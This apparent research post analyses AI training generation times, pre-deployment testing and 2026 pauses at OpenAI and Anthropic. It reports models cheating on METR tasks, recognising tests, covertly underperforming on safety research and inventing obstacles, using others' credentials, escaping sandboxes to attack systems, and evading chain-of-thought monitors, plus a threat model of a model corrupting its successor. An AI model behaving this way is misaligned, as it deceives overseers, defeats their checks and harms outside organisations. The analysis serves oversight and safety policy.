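*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* found that the theory doesn't describe how researchers plan. They typically used chips about two and a half years out of date, and those who answered the team's questions said progress was too unpredictable to plan around. But the theory could become more relevant in an intelligence explosion. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, as in Davidson's spreadsheet, the longest sensible run would be about six weeks. Instead of starting a longer run, a company would usually do better to wait for improved algorithms and then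 train for less time.

Companies might therefore choose shorter runs even if they could easily train for months. Shorter runs would also be harder to regulate, because researchers would have less time to examine checkpoints, and inspectors who visited data centres at intervals might miss a run altogether.

The best recent evidence on how long frontier training takes comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased models, one that finished training in July 2026, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The article says Anthropic had built all three within the previous six months. If so, the first took at most three months to build.

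The article doesn't say whether any of the three models was built on a new base model. Anthropic may have pretrained three models in quick succession, put one base model through three rounds of post-training, or trained several models at the same time. The dates fit either generations of a month or two or a single generation lasting half a year or more.

Reinforcement learning is harder to time because post-training has no natural end. A developer would have to say what counts as one run and whether it used the resulting model for research before starting the next. Cursor's rounds of a few hours show how quickly a company can train and replace a model in daily use, but each round changes the model only slightly.

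### What could stop runs from getting shorter

A run takes as long as the total calculation divided by the speed at which the chips do it:

training time = calculations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful calculations per chip per day)

A company can therefore shorten a run by using more chips, faster chips, a method that needs fewer calculations, or a smaller model. Davidson's sixth doubling reduces the number of calculations, so it doesn't need more hardware.

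Adding chips shortens training only up to a point. The chips process a batch of examples, adjust the model's weights, and then process the next batch with the adjusted weights. More chips can handle a larger batch in the same time, but beyond a certain size, extra examples barely improve each adjustment. Training still requires many adjustments, made one after another. For example, 200,000 adjustments at 20 seconds each take 46 days. To finish much sooner, engineers would have to make each adjustment faster or find a method that needs fewer of them.

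Reinforcement learning on long tasks has a similar problem, because the model has to attempt a task before it can learn from the result. If each attempt takes eight hours and training needs 300 rounds in sequence, the run lasts 100 days. More copies of the model can attempt more tasks in each round, but they cannot make a round shorter. Developers could use shorter tasks, make the model work faster, or start new attempts before the old ones have finished. Tasks that involve waiting for events in the outside world, such as a laboratory experiment, would be the hardest to speed up.

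These two examples don't set a permanent minimum, because AI could help find better methods. But they suggest that to get from months to days, a company would have to redesign its training rather than just buy more hardware.

A shortage of chips could still lengthen generations, since training competes for them with experiments, internal use and paying customers. A company that could train a model in a month using all its chips might take three months instead to keep its other work going. In an intelligence explosion, it would have a strong reason to prioritize training over that other work.

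Data limits usually affect how good a model becomes more than how long training takes. Ord lists missing training data among the things that could limit an intelligence explosion, and suggests that progress may level off on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Data would make a generation take longer if the next model's training had to wait for people to write new tasks, rate answers or collect experimental results. The more of this work AI can do, the less time the company has to wait.

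METR found no serious bottleneck at Anthropic in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data over the next 12 months. The Indian Express reported that METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of these limits had changed several times as it received more information. The finding concerns whether capabilities can keep improving, and they could do so even if every generation took three months.

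Anthropic redacted more than the analysis of bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The public therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic is progressing faster because its generations are shorter or because each one brings a bigger gain. METR was confident only that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

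Staff productivity is a poor guide to generation time. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees may overestimate their productivity or spend the time they save on less important work. They may also finish their tasks quickly and then wait for chips.

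Suppose a generation takes 180 days, with 90 spent on work that staff can speed up and 90 on training that they can't. If staff become 12 times as fast, their work takes 7.5 days, but the generation still takes 97.5. Even with infinitely fast staff, it would take 90 days unless the company also shortened the training.

### What release dates can and cannot reveal

Release dates are much easier to find than training dates, and frequent releases can look like short generations. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists assessment dates for five models that OpenAI released in 2025, and these match the models' release dates. The table shows them alongside the dates of some Anthropic and Google releases in 2026.

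| Developer | Releases | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) to o3 and o4-mini (16 April) | 48 days |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 113 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025) | 104 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 to the announcement of Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 2 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | 48 days |
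| Google | Four Gemini 4 models (mid-October to 18 November 2026) | About 11 days on average |

The dates for Opus 5.5 and the two 5.2 models come from Tech Trenches. The dates for Gemini 4 come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a site of uncertain reliability. The list is incomplete, and some of the models are different products rather than successors to one another.

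Google's releases were far too close together for it to have trained four frontier base models one after another, if a training run takes anything like three months. Google may have post-trained one base model in several ways, or trained models of different sizes at the same time and released them in turn. In either case, the 11-day average is weak evidence of how long Google needs to use one model to build a better one.

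Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, partly credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains and quicker releases, according to 凤凰网's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026), which cites an interview in the *Financial Times*. He has also described AI agents that suggest and test hypotheses, train experimental models and check the results. If he is right, AI is already shortening some of the work of building new models, but he gave no figure for a whole generation.

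OpenAI's releases in 2025 were at most three or four months apart. If the company's perplexity figures are reliable, most of its progress at that time came from post-training, so the frequent releases are not evidence that it was producing better base models at the same rate.

Overlapping development can make generations look shorter than they are. Suppose a company starts a 90-day training run every 45 days. When the first model is finished on day 90, the second run is already half complete. The earliest run the first model can contribute to fully starts on day 90 and ends on day 180, so each generation takes 90 days even though the company finishes a new model every 45. Researchers sometimes change their methods during a run, so a new model might help somewhat with a run already in progress.

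Releases can also come long after a model has started work inside the company. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes people 87 hours. The comparable figure for Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier, was 12 hours, so the task length would have doubled nearly three times in two months. The estimate is converted from other test scores, and METR could not confirm it directly because its own tasks extend only to about 16 hours.

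The two months are also a misleading measure of development time. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. Some version of it therefore existed at about the time Opus 4.6 came out. The jump looked sudden to outsiders partly because Anthropic announced the two models in quick succession.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate apart from a jump at Mythos. Adding the company's recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times and made it much harder to dismiss.

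Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. For each model, companies could report when pretraining began and ended, when post-training produced a usable version, and when staff first used that version for research. They would also need to name the base model, so that regulators could tell a new generation from an update.

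Such reports would show whether generations were getting shorter, but Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an asymptote, because later generations could shrink faster or stop shrinking. Regulators could still act if generations became too short for existing tests. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next base model to January 2027. If that model went from the start of training to research use in six weeks instead of several months, regulators would know that tests designed to take a full quarter no longer fitted between generations.

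## What testing between generations can show

Tests run during a break between models can show whether the next step is safe only if they meet four conditions. The tests must finish before the break ends, and they must measure the abilities that matter for an intelligence explosion. The model must behave in ordinary use much as it did during testing, and staff must deploy the same version that the testers examined. Current tests fall short on all four conditions, though some of the shortfalls are much easier to fix than others.

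### Tests that fit into the break

Testers can finish many checks within days because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, peralice published measurements of how often the model cheated on programming tasks, but warned that such quick work was very tentative (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026).

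Investigations that depend on documents and interviews take much longer. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Those 78 days would fit within a 90-day waiting period but not a 60-day one, and are more than five times Anthropic's own 14-day wait. At least one new model finished training during the study. METR could probably examine a single model faster than a whole company. But its view of possible bottlenecks kept changing during the 11 weeks, so a two-week study might have reached a different answer.

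Rare failures are slow to find however many people are looking. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, testers have to watch about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.95

A company with enough chips could run 30,000 short tasks in a day, but running 30,000 week-long projects would take at least a week and a lot of computing power. As models take on longer jobs, testing them to the same level of confidence will take more time and computing power.

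Writing the tests takes time too. Finding out how long a task takes a skilled person usually requires having one do it, and a 160-hour task is four weeks' work. Testers therefore have to prepare their hardest tasks before the new model exists, when they can only guess what it will be able to do.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure of capability is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length refers to how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model spends on it. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, roughly of the form

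P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half.

In June 2026, METR (2026) applied the method to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to launch as its flagship model. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

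| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The estimates run from a day and a half of human work to nearly seven weeks, and METR considers none of them robust. Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats skill at fooling a scorer as skill at research. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

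METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion was probably right, but relying on the trend is uncomfortable because the main purpose of testing between generations is to find out whether a new model has departed from it.

OpenAI decides for itself when a model's capacity for AI self-improvement becomes dangerous. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, put none of the three GPT-5.6 models at the "High" level for self-improvement. Later that year, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model at that level that OpenAI released, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's tests can therefore detect a change between generations, even if nobody can say precisely how large it was.

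### How much of the research AI already does

A long time horizon in programming does not show that a model speeds up research, so Anthropic also tries to measure its own research directly. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data in a post quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

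The same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on tests and risks that accompanied the release, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress and estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The speed-up would be twofold at a share of 50 per cent and tenfold at 90 per cent. The share of work can therefore rise a long way before the pace changes much, which makes it the better early warning, provided that the ratings are sound.

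METR based its estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

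METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast. A company that had promised to act when AI doubled its research speed could not tell from these numbers whether it had done so.

Anthropic faced almost exactly this problem. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, it described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research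 group says*, METR considers that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold works better as a warning if a company acts once a crossing is plausible, because the next model may be in use before anyone has proved that the threshold was crossed.

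The other indicators are weaker. By August, Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, meaning that better models no longer scored much higher, and Benzinga (2026) reports that this made the company less confident in its assessment. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey Anthropic had cited was little evidence of the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from standard economic models that merging eight times as much code implies at least a doubling of each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

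### Models that recognise tests

Even an accurate measurement of what a model can do does not show what it will do when nobody is testing it. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported an experimental training run in which recognition rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent of cases. In a talk two months later, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn (2025) said that models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. A model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of the test, and less when they added awareness.

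Three researchers who published through METR had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. METR's *Notes* reports that by late 2026 recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that can do this could show its full ability on a capability test but behave better than usual on an alignment test.

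Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in what it writes. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity goes through transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it did so in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The company did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the audit results for it.

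peralice's experiment gives some idea of the effect for a closely related model. Each task contained a tempting shortcut, and peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. If these tentative figures hold up, the same test could have been fairly trustworthy for one model and badly misleading for the next.

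OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases, depending on the model, but also in 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones.

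Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. In a follow-up experiment, telling models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results a great deal. Hsu and Arnesen tested only six models and matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

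Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look safer, so testers can't correct for it by marking every result down by some amount. They have to measure the gap between test results and real use separately for each model and each test, and they can do that only after the model has been in use for a while. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help a company choose between two models, even if the company can't tell from it how safe either one is.

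Researchers can make tests more realistic by building them from real work. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which researchers remove identifying details from users' conversations with an earlier model, then have a new model continue them. For tasks that involve tools, a second model makes up the tools' replies. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in those replies can reveal that the environment is simulated, and that one generation may detect a simulation that the previous one did not. Developers therefore need to improve the tests for each generation as well as run them again.

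Reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, can reveal that it suspects a test, but this method has also become less reliable. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. thezvi notes that GPT-6 Astra could already recognise a test without writing anything about it.

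METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI could catch the model cheating and concealing it, the company would probably also catch something worse. By the same reasoning, a later model with fewer visible faults might be cause for concern, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. A better score could therefore mean either a safer model or a more dangerous one. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't distinguish the two, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

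### Whether testers examine the model that goes to work

Checking that staff are using the same version that was tested mostly requires record-keeping, at least while companies still train distinct models. When METR tested Sol, it received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. An outsider could confirm the match using a hash of the weights, as annawang proposes.

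But the same weights can behave differently with other instructions and tools. METR believes that the wording of a task and the software around the model affect how often it cheats. A company's own researchers may also run far more copies than testers do, and give them access to real passwords, code and computing clusters. OpenAI's auditing agents, which keep altering tasks to provoke a failure, have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. Tests in an environment without credentials or such checks would have missed both. Testers therefore need a record of the tools and permissions the model will have, and a company that adds to them later is in effect using an untested system.

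Outside reviews also arrive late. METR published its opinion of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, 113 days later. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. The review was a valuable check on what Anthropic had told the public in August, but it could not show whether the models Anthropic's researchers had since begun to use were safe.

### What outside evaluators can see

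Outsiders' access can vary a lot, as METR's work in 2026 shows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's October review of another part of that report, was based only on the company's internal version of the document. For the study of research speed, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys.

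| Subject of METR's work | What METR could examine | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Misalignment at Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but did neither |
| Research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything not public, and removed most of the key evidence |

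Even in the study of research speed, Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

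McCandlish also stressed that METR's study was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised to admit. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with them. With an employee's access, they could read incident reports as they came in, follow a training run in progress, and compare a model's test results with its behavior inside the company. This is close to the deep access METR thinks is necessary to find out whether a model has learned to evade monitoring. Embedded evaluators would also save weeks at the start of a break because they would already know the company's systems.

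Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet given evaluators full access, and even full access would not determine who else learns what the evaluators find. If a company can redact an evaluator's conclusions, the evaluator is most useful to the company's own managers. For a government agency to extend a waiting period based on those conclusions, the law has to let evaluators report to the agency directly.

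### A flaw that passes to the next model

The tests described so far treat each model separately, but in recursive self-improvement each model helps build the next. Ord warns that this process could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it. It might write flawed training data, give high scores to the wrong answers, or hide something in the training code. The next model would inherit the fault and help build its own successor.

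This makes a missed fault much more serious. With separate models, testers who overlook something get a fresh chance with the next one. With linked models, the next one may be better at hiding the same fault, and it may have helped to write the tests. The risk also builds up over time. If each generation has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned and passing its tests, the chance that at least one of six generations does so is

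1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent

To guard against this, a company would have to finish testing before the new model touched its successor's data, code or scoring, not just before the successor went into use. The tests would have to look for deliberate concealment as well as ordinary errors, and rely on people or an older model that testers had good reason to trust, because a corrupted model's assessment of itself would be unreliable. Companies are moving away from this last requirement. At Anthropic, Claude already reviews every proposed change to the codebase. Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Those bugs were accidental, and deliberate sabotage should be harder to spot.

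No one has shown that a model has corrupted its successor, but OpenAI has found signs that GPT-6 Astra does worse work when a task is meant for safety research. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company's researchers noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions on safety tasks and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. They then gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra met about 16 per cent of the hidden scoring criteria when the stated purpose was AI capabilities and about 10 per cent when it was safety. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown no such gap.

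OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence of a strategy. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds safety tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse them openly. That is much less alarming than sabotage, but it has a similar effect on the work. Amodei's waiting period would let safety researchers use a new model before capabilities researchers do, but they would benefit less if the model did worse on safety tasks, as Astra did. In most of the sessions where researchers noticed the problem, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Staff found the problem because they were using the model for real work.

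The matched tasks are nonetheless a good model for future tests. They reveal a difference in behaviour without anyone having to know what the AI intends, and they can work even if it never writes down its reasons.

### Why stop for tests that can miss things

Pausing to test a model can be worthwhile even if the test is unreliable. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and testing catches half of the flawed models and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, ten are flawed and testers stop five. Of the 95 that pass, five are still dangerous, or about 5 per cent. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, since it only lowers the risk from 10 per cent to about 5. But the company has kept half of the dangerous models out of its research, which it could not have done without pausing.

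A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. A model that steals credentials in a test can do so and is inclined to under some conditions, whatever it guessed about the test's purpose. OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after imperfect internal tests of this kind.

OpenAI compensates for the weaknesses of each method mainly by combining fixed tests for known faults, observation of models in training and internal use, and auditing agents that search for new faults. If each of the three methods independently missed half of all dangerous flaws, together they would miss only one in eight. But the methods are unlikely to be independent, because a model that is good at recognising artificial situations may recognise both the fixed tests and the audits. Observing real work therefore probably adds more than another artificial test would.

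Critics of the 60-day wait object that it would delay superintelligence by only about four months. That is a strong objection to the wait as a way of slowing AI down, but the short delay also counts in favour of stopping, because a company would give up little for the chance to catch a serious fault.

The most serious danger is false confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, and thezvi takes this as a sign that alignment is falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder with each model. Managers who treat a pass as permission to go faster could be worse off than if they had run no test and stayed cautious. A company can reduce this danger by writing down beforehand which results would lead it to hold a model back, and by treating a failed measurement as a reason to keep waiting. Under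 that rule, OpenAI would have kept GPT-5.6 Sol out of AI research because METR's three estimates for it were so far apart, and would have waited until somebody had built tasks on which the model could not cheat.

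## Whether companies stop when they could

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work several times in 2026. They held back releases, halted training and took models away from their own researchers. Usually they did so after a model had misbehaved, and most of the halted work resumed within weeks. Only one of these decisions delayed the pretraining of a new base model.

### Seven stops in one year

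Anthropic's longest stop applied only to public release. It held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a good part of a lead of several months as a result. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release. Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos Preview by March, so the model could speed up research during the hold. The hold also failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which got into the model the day Anthropic announced it in April.

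The first time OpenAI stopped, it withdrew a model built for long tasks from its own staff after unexpected failures. By 20 July, it had restored limited access and given users more ways to see and control what the model was doing.

The company's next stop was much larger. In July an OpenAI agent left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI barred its frontier models from any job in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later assessed each job before letting it resume. These restrictions were in addition to the two-week halt to reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. The company also moved resources to safety work, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing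 Down Its AI Training* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the August measures. Early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards even during development. OpenAI let the large run go ahead on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The large run is unlikely to have produced Astra, at least the version that customers received, because the release began six days after the run went ahead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* had nevertheless described Astra as the model the run would produce.

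The August measures included small pauses that could recur at any time. If an automated monitor raises an alert about a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers. Unlike the cost of a two-week halt, this cost continues for as long as the monitoring does.

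In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed these events on 23 October.

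OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during those 11 days. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to concerns the company's researchers had raised. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it gave up one release but continued the product line.

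In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a set of practice tasks and the software in which a model attempts them.

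In the last stop of the year, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. Mathur reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay did not affect the models customers already use. The delay was still in force on 3 December.

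| Stop | Trigger | Stage stopped | Duration | What continued | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Skill at finding software flaws | Public release | About four months; ended in June | Use inside the company | Anyone could see that the public did not have it |
| OpenAI withdraws a long-horizon model | Failures during internal use | Internal use | Ended by 20 July, with limited access | Work with other models | OpenAI |
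| OpenAI's August pause | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's possible "Critical" level | Reinforcement learning and some internal use | Two weeks for the latest models; until 28 August for the largest run | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments | Break-ins at three organisations | Part of reinforcement learning; external cyber tests | Several weeks | Training in lower-risk environments | Anthropic |
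| OpenAI's September pause | Research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days; ended on 1 October | Security tests with AI agents | OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Public release | Version never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed | Development of later versions | Anyone could see that it was not on sale |
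| Anthropic postpones pretraining | No incident | Start of a new base model | At least six weeks; due to end in January | Smaller-scale research, internal use and releases | Anthropic |

Other companies also delayed models. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

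### Few of the stops came between generations

Only the postponement of pretraining fell strictly between generations. Two other stops came just before a public release. The remaining four interrupted training, testing or internal use after a model had done something its developers did not want. OpenAI's August pause is a partial exception, because the company had planned the largest run and could hold all of it back. But that was a post-training run, and OpenAI still held it back because of an incident and a warning about a specific model.

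None of the seven came between the end of a model's training and its first use in research, the period that Anthropic's new 14-day rule covers. This is the most useful time to stop for anyone hoping to interrupt an intelligence explosion, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have stopped then in 2026. OpenAI withdrew its long-horizon model only after staff had begun to work with it.

This pattern is closer to *AI 2027*, where the chance to stop comes when a deceptive model is discovered, than to the hope that each new generation will prompt a decision. Managers have a reason to act after an incident and often learn from it what to repair, whereas a finished training run gives them a model to examine but no particular reason to hold it back. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same year, and Tech Trenches complains that the products that earn money arrived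 on schedule.

Companies still stopped for longer between stages than in the middle of training. Anthropic withheld Mythos for about four months and put off pretraining for at least six weeks, whereas OpenAI's two halts to training lasted 14 and 11 days. Cost probably explains much of the difference. A company that has not yet started a run can give its staff and chips other work, while one that breaks off a run has to leave expensive plans unfinished. Some of the shorter stops may also have ended quickly because engineers had fixed the fault.

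However, the length of a stop is a poor measure of how much it slowed recursive self-improvement, because the longest stops interfered least with AI research. Anthropic kept using Mythos internally throughout, and its smaller experiments continue while it waits to start pretraining. OpenAI's September pause was far shorter, but for 11 days it took the company's best models away from most of the people who would have used them to build the next ones.

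The companies' main reasons for stopping were break-ins, escapes, misbehaviour in tests, and the security of model weights, rather than AI speeding up research too much. Speed did play some part in August. OpenAI wrote that rapid progress in its internal research had made its safety work more urgent, and in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman described model progress as "now extremely rapid". But METR's finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research did not lead to a stop, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was the company's first public model at the "High" level for self-improvement.

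So far, companies have stopped after events like break-ins, which happen on a particular day, harm somebody, and usually have a cause that engineers can fix. Faster research shows up as a disputed estimate with a wide range, and it looks like success to the company. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin without such an event.

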